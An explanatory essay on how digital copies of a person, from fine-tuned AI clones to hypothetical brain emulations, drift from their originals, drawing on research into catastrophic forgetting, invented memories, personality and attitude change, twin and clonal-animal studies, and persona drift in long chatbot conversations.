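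Further training can make a fine-tuned clone lose memories more drastically. The clone doesn't store each fact in a separate place, and the same internal parameters, or weights, contribute to many different answers. Suppose a company trains a model on the messages Ruth wrote up to the age of 40, and later trains it again using only messages from her forties. At each step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the new text and shifts the weights slightly to make that text more probable. The calculation leaves out the old messages, so the program also shifts weights that the old answers depended on. After many such steps, the clone may give wrong answers about Ruth's thirties where it once gave right ones. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting, which *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) defines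 as a sharp decline in performance on past tasks after a model trains on new data.

How much a model loses in further training varies widely. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists studies with losses of around 2% and around 10% on a standard test of general knowledge, and one in which some models hardly changed. Another study on the list found that further training had skewed the model's inference about which task it was doing, without erasing the old abilities.

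*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the numbers a model uses to score each possible next word, specifically the numbers for words that are rare in the new text. The experiments didn't involve clones of people, but if the result carries over, the clone's vocabulary for church life would be especially at risk, because Ruth stopped writing about church in her forties.

Changing one training setting removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in those experiments. In practice, builders usually reduce forgetting through replay, which means mixing old data in with the new. *MSSR* (2026) recommends replay over more complicated remedies, and anyone who has kept Ruth's earlier messages can use it. Builders can also avoid the problem altogether by keeping the copy frozen.

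Clones also invent memories. In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) examined a gift book about her own life, for which language models had written 366 first-person anecdotes, one for each day of the year. The models had received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. An AI auditor compared the anecdotes with her memoirs, articles and talks and could confirm only 12, leaving 96.7% unconfirmed. Many of these might still be true, since most of what happens to people never gets written down, but 19 contradicted the records. The models repeatedly invented children Renze doesn't have and a car crash in adulthood. Most often, they placed an invented scene in a real setting, such as a company where she had worked.

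Renze ran a test closer to a clone by having a newer model, GPT-5.4, rewrite 60 of the entries with relevant excerpts from her records in the prompt. She told it to use only what the records supported and to admit when it didn't know. Even then, 50 of the 60 anecdotes failed the check. The task may exaggerate the problem because it called for a story every day, whereas a clone can decline to answer a question. It also covered only one woman. Language models did the checking, but second checks of two samples agreed with the first on whether the anecdote could be confirmed in at least 95% of entries.

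The clones in Hu and colleagues' study made a subtler error by inventing reasons. When one of the fictional people had a private change of heart, a model attributed it to a touching moment with a child, a more appealing explanation. When another looked at many jobs without deciding anything, a model treated the search as a decision. Hu and colleagues blame this partly on memory systems that record what people did but not the change in belief that explains why they later acted differently.

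### What a brain emulation would forget

A brain emulation would have no archive of the shared memories unless someone gave it one. It would forget over time much as its original does, and recalling an event could alter its memory of that event too. But which memories a person keeps depends partly on what they later talk about and what they are reminded of, and these would differ between the two from the day the copy was made. If Ruth's brother phones her every week, his voice will keep reminding her of their childhood, while her emulation may have nobody to talk to about it.

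Suppose that Ruth and her emulation each still remember two thirds of the events they once shared, a little more than Storms remembered from his diary. If each forgot events independently and at random, both would remember four ninths of the events, only one would remember another four ninths, and neither would remember the last ninth. The real overlap would probably be larger, because distinctive events tend to stay in memory. Still, the two could have equally good memories and disagree about a large part of their common past. Even when both remembered an event, each would have rebuilt the memory separately, with no original left to compare it with.

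### Whether talking to a chatbot changes a person's own memories

An AI clone might also alter what its original remembers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with ordinary chatbots.

Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test, while the others first answered questions from a survey or one of two chatbots posing as the police. Five of these questions contained false information. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had got out of their car, although they had arrived on foot. One chatbot ran on a language model and had instructions to agree with participants and elaborate on their answers. Its group gave false answers to 36.4% of the test questions about the five false points, compared with 21.6% for the survey group and 10.8% for the group that went straight to the test. A week later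 the chatbot group's rate was almost unchanged at 36.8%, but the gap between it and the group that had received no misleading questions had narrowed, because ordinary forgetting had raised that group's rate to 20.4%.

Two experiments from 2025, summarised by the MIT Media Lab, suggest that AI can give people false memories. In one, 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. Some of the summaries and chatbot discussions included false details. The misleading discussions produced more false memories than the misleading summaries. In the other, 200 people looked at photographs and later saw them again, some in altered form. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited versions had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the unedited pictures again.

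In all three experiments, participants remembered videos, articles or photographs that the researchers had given them, and the misinformation was deliberate. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) came slightly closer to personal memory in *The AI Memory Gap*. They asked 184 people which ideas and texts they had produced themselves and which with AI, and found that people misremember this. No published experiment seems to have tested whether talking with a clone of themselves changes people's memories of their own lives.

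There is anecdotal evidence, however, from Requarth's interviews with users of Sora, a now-closed app that made videos of its users in imaginary scenes. One man watched himself climb Mount Rushmore, and weeks later he had a faint feeling of having done it. A woman found the videos set in her own apartment more unsettling than the fantastical ones. Loftus told Requarth that people can easily reject an implausible scene, such as a stay in a Siberian prison. If that is right, the invented anecdotes in Renze's gift book are more dangerous than implausible ones, because they are set in places where she really worked.

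### Ruth's forgotten quarrel

Suppose that when Ruth was 38, her brother sold their father's watch without asking her, to pay off a debt. At 40 she told the interviewer that she would never trust him with anything of the family's again, and her frozen clone has the transcript. By 50 she has forgotten the quarrel, and the two have lunch every Sunday. Her brother offers to look after their mother's piano while she spends a year abroad. Ruth wants to accept, but her clone says Ruth would refuse.

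The clone is a better guide than Ruth to what she was like at 40, since Ruth would probably get it wrong if asked what she would have said then. But Ruth knows better what she is like now. Forgetting why she was once angry doesn't make her mistaken about what she wants today, just as someone who has come to like olives doesn't need to remember hating them.

It is harder to say what Ruth's considered judgment would be. With full information, she would take into account the watch, which she has forgotten and which plainly bears on whether to leave the piano with her brother. She would also take into account ten years of Sunday lunches, which the clone knows nothing about. Since each of them lacks something important, the obvious remedy is to show Ruth the transcript and let her decide.

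Her decision will then depend on whether she forgave her brother or only forgot what he did. If he apologised and bought the watch back, and she forgave him for it, the transcript may also remind her of the apology, and she will still say yes. If her anger faded only because the memory did, she may well say no. The clone will struggle to tell these cases apart even if its builder updates it with her messages. People often complain in writing and reconcile in person, so the messages may include the quarrel but not how it ended.

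Forgetting the quarrel may have done Ruth good, and bringing it back could spoil a friendship to save a piano. That is a good reason not to mention the watch every time her brother comes up. It is a weaker reason when she is about to give him something she could never replace and might decide differently if she knew. She should then see her own words, with their date, rather than the clone's account, because the clone may embellish and she may later remember the embellishment as fact.

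A brain emulation of Ruth would remember the quarrel as something it had lived through, but it would have no transcript to show her. After ten years of going over the quarrel, it might remember the details differently, and any grudge would now be its own rather than hers. If it had forgiven her brother while still remembering the watch, that would be some evidence that Ruth would forgive him too once she knew. If it were still furious, that might only be because, unlike Ruth, it had never had lunch with him.

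## How far do a person's values and preferences move over the years?

Ruth softened towards her brother because she had forgotten the watch. People also change their minds while still remembering what they used to think, as Ruth did about the church. A frozen copy goes out of date as fast as the original changes, and some parts of a person change much faster than others.

### Average change and rank order

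Psychologists measure personality change in two ways. Average change is the shift in a group's mean score as its members age. Rank-order stability is how closely people keep their places relative to one another, measured by the correlation between their scores at two dates. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept their place, and 0 means the old ranking doesn't help predict the new one.

In *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations over six years, so the average student ended up more agreeable than about three quarters of the students had been at the start. The rank-order correlation was only 0.50, which means that students who began one standard deviation above the class mean were, on average, only half a standard deviation above it six years later.

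A frozen copy misses both kinds of change. Suppose it keeps its original's first score exactly, and the spread of scores in the group stays the same. Its expected squared error, in standard deviations, is then

d² + 2(1 − r)

where d is the average change and r is the rank-order correlation. For the students' agreeableness this comes to 0.52 + 1.00. So even here, where the average change was unusually large, about two thirds of the error comes from people changing places. That is the harder part to correct. A builder who knows someone's age can allow for the average change, but has no way of telling whether this particular person has moved up or down without new information about them.

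On average, personality traits change slowly over most of adult life. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. Even extraversion, which had the largest net change, fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation per decade. Wright and colleagues also added up the sizes of all the yearly rises and falls, which came to 1.91 standard deviations for conscientiousness. But random fluctuations in the yearly estimates inflate that total, so the net figures are a safer guide to how much people changed.

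Averages can also hide a great deal of individual change. In the same surveys, 90-year-olds went to church almost exactly as often as 15-year-olds (a difference of 0.001 standard deviations), yet some people, like Ruth, stop going, and others start.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) is the classic source on rank order. It combines 3,217 correlations from 152 studies, all adjusted to an interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation was 0.31 in childhood, 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at age 30 and about 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Putting 0.74 into the formula gives an error of 0.52 from changes in rank. The average change in extraversion over 6.7 years would add about 0.005.

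Bleidorn, Schwaba and Zheng updated this work with hundreds of newer studies in *Personality Stability and Change* (2022). They found slightly smaller average changes over the lifespan than earlier estimates, except that emotional stability rose more. Narrow traits were less stable than broad ones, which makes it harder for a copy to stay faithful, since people usually want a copy to capture particular habits, not just general sociability. Bleidorn and colleagues also warn that the older estimates for each age group often depended on a handful of studies. The contrast between students and adults is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rise after 30 is less certain.

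Correlations also fall as the interval grows. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) reanalyses some early studies and estimates a correlation of 0.96 over one year. If people change at a constant rate, which they may not, that implies a correlation of about 0.65 over ten years, and only about 0.07 between someone's personality at 14 and at 77. A team led by Deary looked for stability between those two ages in 174 people. In *Once Dependable, Always Dependable?*, Moyer quotes another researcher's doubt that so small a study can show whether there is "truly zero stability". With 174 people, a real correlation of 0.07 would be almost impossible to tell from none.

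### How noise makes people look changeable

Some of this apparent change is measurement error, the same inconsistency that shows up when people retake a survey after two weeks. Suppose Ruth has a firm view on a yes-or-no question but reports it correctly only nine times in ten. The chance that she gives the same answer twice is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A repeated survey would therefore record a change of mind 18% of the time, even though her view stayed the same.

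A copy that always gave her real view would match her answer 90% of the time, so it would predict her answer better than her previous answer does. If her view didn't change, the copy would be as accurate in thirty years as next month.

Researchers can correct a correlation for this kind of error by dividing it by the questionnaire's correlation with itself over a short interval. If a personality test correlates at 0.85 with itself over two weeks, then a correlation of 0.74 over 6.7 years becomes 0.74 / 0.85, or 0.87, for the underlying trait. The 0.85 is only an illustration, but any realistic figure makes adults look steadier than the raw correlation does.

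People are especially inconsistent in their choices about money, as Park and colleagues found when their participants replayed the economic games. A slow drift in someone's generosity or appetite for risk would therefore be hard to detect from one test at 40 and another at 50.

### Settled views or lasting changes of mind

Sociologists disagree about whether adults really revise their opinions or mostly fluctuate around settled ones. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, put each possibility into an equation. In the active updating model, a person's answer today is their last answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since:

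y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

Each change becomes the starting point for the next one, so a person can wander a long way over time. In the settled dispositions model, the person has a fixed tendency U, formed earlier in life, and events push the answer away from it only temporarily:

y(t) = U + v(t)

A frozen copy becomes steadily less accurate if people keep updating their views. If their dispositions are settled, the copy could stay accurate for decades, apart from noise, as long as it captured those dispositions correctly. A clone made from one interview may instead record that afternoon's mood as a settled view.

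Two interviews can't distinguish the models, because either one allows people to change their answers. Three can. If changes last, someone's second answer is the best guide to their third, and the first answer adds nothing. If people return to a baseline, the first and second answers are equally useful. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

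where β shows how predictable people are overall and φ shows how much more the recent answer counts. A φ of 0.5 means no sign of lasting change, and it moves towards 1 as lasting changes become more common.

They applied this to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, using three groups of Americans, each interviewed three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of the questions, about 40%, a model with no updating fitted the data better.

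A question about abortion after rape shows how many people this means. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all the changes had been temporary, about 129 people would by chance have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the extra 18, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. That count is probably too low, because about half of those with lasting changes would already be among the expected 129. Including them gives about 37 people, or 1.6%. Still, this question showed more updating than three quarters of the others.

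If 1% of people change their minds for good on a given question every two years, about 5% of frozen copies will give an outdated answer to it after ten years. But at the same rate across all 183 questions, the average person would change their mind for good on about nine of them in that decade. A clone of Ruth could therefore do very well on a survey while missing several of the things that had changed most about her.

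Religious activity was an exception, among the subjects with the most lasting change, and older people changed more than younger ones in how often they took part. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who then help to keep them going. Leaving could last for a similar reason, as Ruth's Sundays fill up with lunches that keep her from going back. Party allegiance also had more lasting change than general political outlook, which had none after the age of 30.

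People's answers to all six questions on gay rights showed lasting change during a period when leading politicians were changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana was also growing, but mostly because younger generations were replacing older ones. So a shift in public opinion doesn't necessarily make a copy out of date.

However, a copy can go out of date while its original stays the same. φ was highest for confidence in the executive branch of government, reaching 0.95 in the group interviewed from 2008 to 2012. The president changed between the first and second interviews, so people were judging a different administration, while a copy frozen in 2008 would still give its original's opinion of George W. Bush.

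The method may underestimate updating. Measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5, because a mistaken answer looks the same as a brief change of mind. If everyone moves in the same direction at once, the movement shows up in α rather than φ. Settled answers also aren't necessarily deep convictions. Kiley's dissertation, *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examines 544 questions to separate durable opinions from answers that people construct on the spot from their existing beliefs. A clone that has stored only the answer will not know how its original would construct one when the question comes up in a new form.

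Lersch (2023) gives the most direct reply in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, objecting that the evidence for settled dispositions comes from short-running surveys. He argues that longer ones increasingly show people's attitudes and values changing after major life transitions. His model, which he applies to six long-running surveys, allows for both a strong early imprint and later change. The objection is a strong one because, in any four years, most people don't have their first child, fall seriously ill or retire. A short survey could therefore correctly find that few people change, but miss the years in which they do.

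### Parenthood, illness and retirement

Some of Kiley and Vaisey's own results fit this objection. They found some lasting change in views on how many children a family should ideally have, and on whether children should obey or think for themselves. They suggest that becoming a parent might be responsible, though they did not test this. Older people also updated their views more than younger people did on whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey propose that people may have no clear view on such matters until they have to consider them. If so, a copy made when the person is 40 would have only provisional views on some of the questions that will matter most at 60.

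Illness can change a person's decisions without changing the values behind them. In the surveys that Wright and colleagues combined, limitations due to poor health rose by almost two standard deviations between the ages of 15 and 90, far more than any personality trait changed. Suppose Ruth has always loved the sea and at 65 has bad knees. Her frozen clone would correctly report that she loves the sea but, not knowing about her knees, would recommend the holiday flat on the fourth floor. Illness may also change the values themselves, including wishes about medical treatment.

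The effects of retirement are harder to isolate, since people retire at around the same ages. Average satisfaction with leisure fell from youth to midlife, rose until about retirement age and then levelled off. This could reflect retirement, children leaving home or simply age. Similarly, the medical students became more agreeable and slightly less conscientious during their training, but those figures alone don't show whether the training was the cause.

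A life event is a useful warning that a person's views may have changed, even when nobody knows how. A builder who hears that Ruth has been widowed can't infer her new views from that, but has good reason to stop relying on her old ones.

### The end of history illusion

Ruth at 40 might have gladly signed a document letting her clone speak for her at 50, because she couldn't imagine losing her faith. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) claims that people of all ages make this mistake. They think they have changed a lot but expect to change little from now on.

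In their main study, Quoidbach and colleagues gave a short personality test to 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68, recruited through the website of a French television show about happiness. Half then filled it in again as they would have done ten years earlier, and half as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the changes people predicted with those remembered by people ten years older, such as 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds, and found that the predicted changes were smaller. They found the same pattern for basic values, such as security and success, and for preferences, such as favourite food, music and hobbies. The older participants were, the less change in values they remembered or expected.

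In *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (2013), Jarrett objects that Quoidbach and colleagues never followed anyone over time, so people may have remembered more change than took place. Quoidbach and colleagues had anticipated this and compared their results with a survey that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a higher number means less change, actual change scored 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember past change accurately but to predict too little future change.

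But the surveys used different personality tests, and the 0.52 includes noise from testing people on two separate days. Participants who remembered or predicted a change gave both sets of answers in one sitting. Without that noise, the measured change would be smaller, so people's memories of change would look exaggerated and their predictions would be more accurate.

Jarrett also points out that someone may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Ruth thinks she is equally likely to become more outgoing or less, her best guess is her current score. When the researchers instead asked 1,163 people how much they would change as a person, the predictions were still lower than the amount of change that people ten years older reported. That answers the objection about direction, but the comparison still relies on the older people's memory.

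A later dispute used real follow-up data, but it measured life satisfaction, which is not a value. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, studied 2,390 Americans who rated their lives from 0 to 10, predicted their rating ten years ahead, and rated their lives again about nine years later. The average barely changed, although people under 60 had tended to expect an improvement. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted correctly or expected too much change.

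Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that average life satisfaction can stay nearly the same while individuals' satisfaction keeps changing, because rises and falls offset each other. When they measured the size of each person's change, whether up or down, they found that people changed more than they had predicted. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, got the same result with this measure, with an average real change of 0.97 points against a predicted 0.82. But only 36% of people had expected too little change, while 38% were right and 26% had expected too much.

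Quoidbach and colleagues chose the more relevant measure for a copy, since a copy that stays the same is equally wrong whether the original has become happier or sadder. But noise could explain much of the 0.15-point gap. Ratings on two different days would differ somewhat even if nobody's life had changed, whereas people gave their current rating and their prediction on the same day. So the study is weak evidence that most people underestimate how much they will change.

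Some further support comes from Wright and colleagues, who asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime in people generally. Respondents rated the main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else, including self-esteem and life satisfaction, although the long-running surveys showed changes of similar size. Vanity and poor memory of their own pasts don't easily explain these ratings, because the question was about other people.

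Quoidbach and colleagues also tried to show that the illusion costs people money. One group of participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, while a second group would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play in the next week. Jarrett replies that the second group knew how their old favourites had turned out, and might have disliked the later albums or already seen the band several times.

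Someone who authorises a copy is in much the same position as the person who buys the concert ticket early. Whether or not most people underestimate how much they will change, more than a third of those in the life satisfaction study did, and Ruth at 40 cannot reliably tell whether she is doing the same. Her confidence when she signs is poor evidence that she will still believe the same things at 50, so the authorisation should expire, and sooner for the subjects on which people change fastest.

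| Speed of drift | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Broad personality traits in middle age | Correlation of about 0.74 over 6.7 years, before correcting for noise |
| Slow | Views on race, gender and civil liberties | No sign of lasting change over four years on more than half of the questions |
| Slow after 30 | General political outlook | No sign of lasting change over four years |
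| Faster | Personality in the college years | Correlation of 0.54 over 6.7 years |
| Faster | Religious activity, party allegiance | Among the clearest signs of lasting change over four years |
| Fast | Opinions of the current government, one's own job prospects | Answers change when circumstances do, even if the person's values stay the same |

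## How does the copy change on its own?

Even if Ruth never changed her mind again, her copy could become less like her. A brain emulation would keep having experiences and change because of them. An AI clone doesn't live through anything, but its answers can shift during a long conversation or when a company changes the software it runs on.

### Why two identical minds would separate

Suppose the firm had scanned Ruth's brain at 40 instead of interviewing her, and the emulation was exact. Ruth goes home, and the emulation wakes in a simulated room. From then on they see and hear different things, so they form different memories.

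Giving the copy and the original the same surroundings would delay their divergence but wouldn't prevent it. Brains are noisy, so a nerve cell that receives the same signal twice may fire the first time and not the second. A computer program gives the same results if it runs twice with the same inputs and the same random numbers. Two emulations of Ruth could therefore stay identical for as long as they received identical data, but an emulation could not stay identical to the living Ruth.

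Small differences matter only if they grow. A difference that doubled every minute would be about a million times larger after twenty minutes, while one that halved every minute would soon be negligible. Both kinds probably occur in a brain. A stray thought about the piano may lead Ruth to ring her brother, while her emulation, which didn't have the thought, doesn't ring him. But most stray thoughts lead to nothing. So the two might be thinking different things within seconds and still agree about God and debt for years.

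They might also live at different speeds. The economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016) and expects a typical one to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. At that speed, an emulation would live through ten years in less than four days. If Ruth paused for a minute before answering a question, her emulation would experience a wait of nearly 17 hours. It would probably spend most of its time with other emulations and pick up its new opinions from them. Calendar time would then be a poor guide to how far the two had diverged, and the amount each had experienced since the scan would be a better one.

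The emulation would also know that it is a copy. It would remember Ruth's house and job but not have them. As a Catholic, it would have to work out whether it has a soul and whether a priest would hear its confession. If it lost its faith over this in the first week, that would be because it applied the values it shares with Ruth to a situation she isn't in, not because of noise or a change in its values.

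### Identical mice and clonal fish

Nobody has copied a mind, so the nearest evidence comes from animals with the same genes. For a 2013 paper, Freund and colleagues kept 40 genetically identical female mice in one large enclosure for three months. Each mouse carried a tag, and 20 antennas around the enclosure recorded where it went. Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* is an annotated edition of the paper.

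The researchers measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure, which they called roaming entropy. If pᵢ is the share of its time that a mouse spends near antenna i, the entropy is

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A mouse that stayed at one antenna the whole time would score zero, and one that divided its time equally among all 20 would get the highest possible score. Over the three months, the variance between the mice's scores rose 22-fold.

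That figure exaggerates the divergence because it comes from a running total over four periods. If every mouse had kept the same habits throughout, its total would have ended at four times its first score, so the gaps between mice would have been four times as wide and the variance 16 times as large. Better evidence of divergence is that a mouse's score in the first period did not reliably predict how its total would grow. It would have done so if habits had been fixed from the start.

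Later experiments support this. In *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, researchers tracked 38 mice for twelve weeks and compared their roaming in separate blocks of 21 nights, which avoids the problem with running totals. The differences between mice still increased. Some roamed as evenly at the end as at the beginning, while others came to favour fewer places. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports that mice in another shared enclosure also diverged over time.

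One likely cause is feedback, which *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* proposes as a general explanation. A mouse that happens to explore a little more has more varied experiences, which change its brain and may lead it to explore even more. In the 2013 experiment, mice that roamed more widely grew more new neurons in the hippocampus (a correlation of 0.46), but the correlation doesn't show whether the roaming or the neuron growth came first.

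The differences can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Zocher, Schilling and colleagues (2020), in *Early-life environmental enrichment generates persistent individualized behavior in mice*, found that the mice still behaved differently from one another after they left the enclosure. Returning Ruth and her emulation to the same surroundings might therefore do little to make them more alike.

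Mice that share an enclosure also affect one another, and a timid mouse may roam less because a bolder one chases it away. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, studied individuality with and without this influence in the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose young are clones of their mother. They moved some newborns into separate, standardised compartments immediately, and others after one or four weeks in a group of four. At seven weeks old, each fish swam alone in an unfamiliar tank on four different days. Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation in how far the fish swam. Fish that had lived in groups differed from one another no more than those that had always been alone.

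These genetically identical fish may already have been different at birth. In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues photographed 26 isolated mollies every three seconds, eleven hours a day, for ten weeks. The fish had consistently different swimming speeds on their first day. The differences widened over time, and a fish's speed in the first week still predicted its speed in the tenth week well.

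Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers. Differences between mothers explained about 66% of the variation in swimming speed, and other lasting differences between fish explained only 6%. For time spent near a shelter, mothers explained 2% and other lasting differences 27%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of the mother on speed, but they had only eight mothers and about a quarter as many fish. Some of what looked like individuality in the smaller studies may have come from the mothers, perhaps through hormones or chemical marks on the DNA.

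Gallagher and colleagues also exposed half their fish to water from the tank of a predator that was fed live fish. The exposed fish swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter. But they still differed from one another as much as the unexposed fish did, and in both groups individual behaviour became more consistent over four weeks. A shared experience can therefore change everyone in the same direction without making them more alike. Ruth and her emulation might both become more cautious after the same financial crisis and still disagree about the loan.

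All these animals were young and began with few or no memories, whereas a copied adult would share decades of memories and settled habits with her original. The experiments are good evidence that the same genes and nearly the same surroundings don't keep two individuals alike, but we can't infer from them how quickly an exact copy of a 40-year-old would diverge.

### Identical twins

Human twins can be compared over a whole lifetime. *Genetics of Personality Development* (Tucker-Drob and Briley, 2015) reports that genes account for about 40 to 60% of the differences between people's personalities, and that most of the rest comes from influences that twins in the same family don't share. If so, identical twins' scores on a personality trait should correlate at about 0.4 to 0.6. Middle-aged people's own scores on tests taken nearly seven years apart correlate more strongly than that, so a middle-aged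 woman's old score is usually a better guide to her personality than her identical twin's new one.

Twins also differ in their attitudes and plans. *The winding roads to adulthood* covers 57 traits in young adults, including aspirations and views on relationships, and attributes an average of 59% of the differences between people to influences that twins don't share. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* reports that in a large Australian sample, identical twins' conservatism scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. The twins are probably more alike than these correlations suggest, because measurement error in the questionnaires also lowers the correlations.

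It is less clear that twins keep growing apart. *The importance of genotype-by-age interactions for the development of repeatable behavior*, summarising earlier research, describes environmental effects on personality as accumulating until they outweigh genetic ones in old age. But Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, used data on Swedish twins aged 36 to 91 to test two accounts of how people and their surroundings affect each other. In the first, people choose surroundings that suit their traits, and the surroundings then strengthen those traits. In the second, the surroundings only keep the traits as they are. The second account generally fitted better, so one twin may stay more sociable than the other for decades without the gap widening.

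Twins can also become more alike in some ways. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, which compares twins and their families in three age groups, found that people's political attitudes tended to vary more at older ages. But for authoritarianism, experiences that only the twins share also had a larger effect at older ages. *Longitudinal, genome-scale analysis of DNA methylation in twins* cites a study of 46 identical pairs in which DNA methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active, became less alike in some pairs and more alike in others.

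An emulation would start out much more similar to its original than one twin is to the other. Twins share their genes and often a childhood home, but an emulation would also begin with the original's memories, beliefs and intentions. Its later life might be far stranger than a twin's, though, because it would have no biological body and might run at a different speed. The correlation between twins is therefore not a reliable guide to how similar an emulation and its original would remain.

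### How an emulation might age

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that an emulation's mind would age even if its hardware were replaced whenever it wore out. He thinks human minds become less flexible partly because brain tissue deteriorates and partly because of what they have learned. A mind adapts to the tasks and surroundings it meets, and the accumulated adaptations make it harder to adapt to something new. He compares this to a large computer program that programmers have modified for years. Eventually each change breaks something else, and writing a new program becomes cheaper than continuing to repair the old one.

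He therefore expects experienced emulations to lose their jobs to younger copies that employers can train afresh. The old ones could retire, perhaps running at a slower speed, which would cost less.

The comparison with software is suggestive but untested, because no emulation exists yet. People gain experience as they age biologically, so it is hard to tell how much of their rigidity comes from each. If most of it comes from ageing tissue, a well-maintained emulation might stay flexible for centuries.

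If Hanson is right, an emulation's drift would slow as it gained experience. That wouldn't necessarily keep it faithful to Ruth, because it would settle on whatever views it held by then. Running at a thousand times human speed, it would have a 90-year-old's experience less than three weeks after the scan. It might then be much less open to changing its views than Ruth, who would still be 40.

### AI clones that slip out of character

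An AI clone can drift within a single conversation. *Persistent Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models told to play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, in conversations of over a hundred rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the other half asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon or finding a shortbread recipe.

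To see how the models changed, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from beginning to end, and asked the same test questions after each cut. The questions measured personality traits, knowledge of the character and how well the model followed instructions. Another language model graded most of the answers, and its grades agreed fairly well with one researcher's own ratings of 250 examples.

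The models became less faithful to their characters as the conversations went on, especially when the user asked for help with tasks. Their personality scores moved from the character's towards those of the same model playing no character. At the start, certain words and phrases distinguished the characters from the plain model, such as talk of fighting when a model played the boastful Gaston. By the last round, there were 41% fewer of these patterns.

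Every conversation fit within the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. The longest conversations ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model, and the smallest window was 131,000 tokens. The description of the character was therefore still in the prompt at the end. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the description's effect and that the model's usual behaviour takes over.

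The result is a problem for anyone using a clone of Ruth, because people often want a clone to help with tasks. Ruth's accountant might spend an afternoon going through receipts with it and then ask whether she would take out the loan. By then, the clone might answer more like a generic assistant. It would be safer to ask in a new conversation, where the earlier text can't affect the answer.

These conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. Larger models lost less of their characters than smaller ones, though even the largest lost some. All seven models are now at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. A clone with a two-hour interview in its prompt may stay in character longer than a model with a short description of a vampire, and fine-tuning might help too, but the experiment tested neither.

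Peng and colleagues' clones started out too close to the average person, and a long conversation may move a clone even closer.

### When a company changes the software

Even a frozen copy can change, because many clones run on a company's model, which the company may retire or replace. A builder can put Ruth's interview into the new model's prompt. If the old clone was fine-tuned, though, the builder usually has to repeat the training, because the adjusted parameters fit only the model they came from.

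Park and colleagues' clones matched people only slightly better on the survey after a change of model. But many individual answers can change even when the overall score barely does. Suppose that two models each match Ruth on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. The old model is right and the new one wrong on 0.80 × 0.20, or 16%, of the questions, and the reverse is true on another 16%. The two clones therefore give different answers to 32% of the questions, although they are equally accurate. In practice, fewer answers would change, because both models use the same interview and their mistakes would probably overlap. Still, Ruth's accountant might get a different answer about the loan the day after the model is replaced, even though nothing about Ruth has changed.

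The software around the model can change while the model stays the same. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a personal AI agent into a core model, external tools, memories of the user, learned skills and rules about safety or privacy. Any of these can change separately, and a change to one can cause failures in another. In the paper's example, an update to a statistics tool may cause one failed request for someone who has barely used the agent, while a heavy user may have saved notes and automatic reports that depend on the old version.

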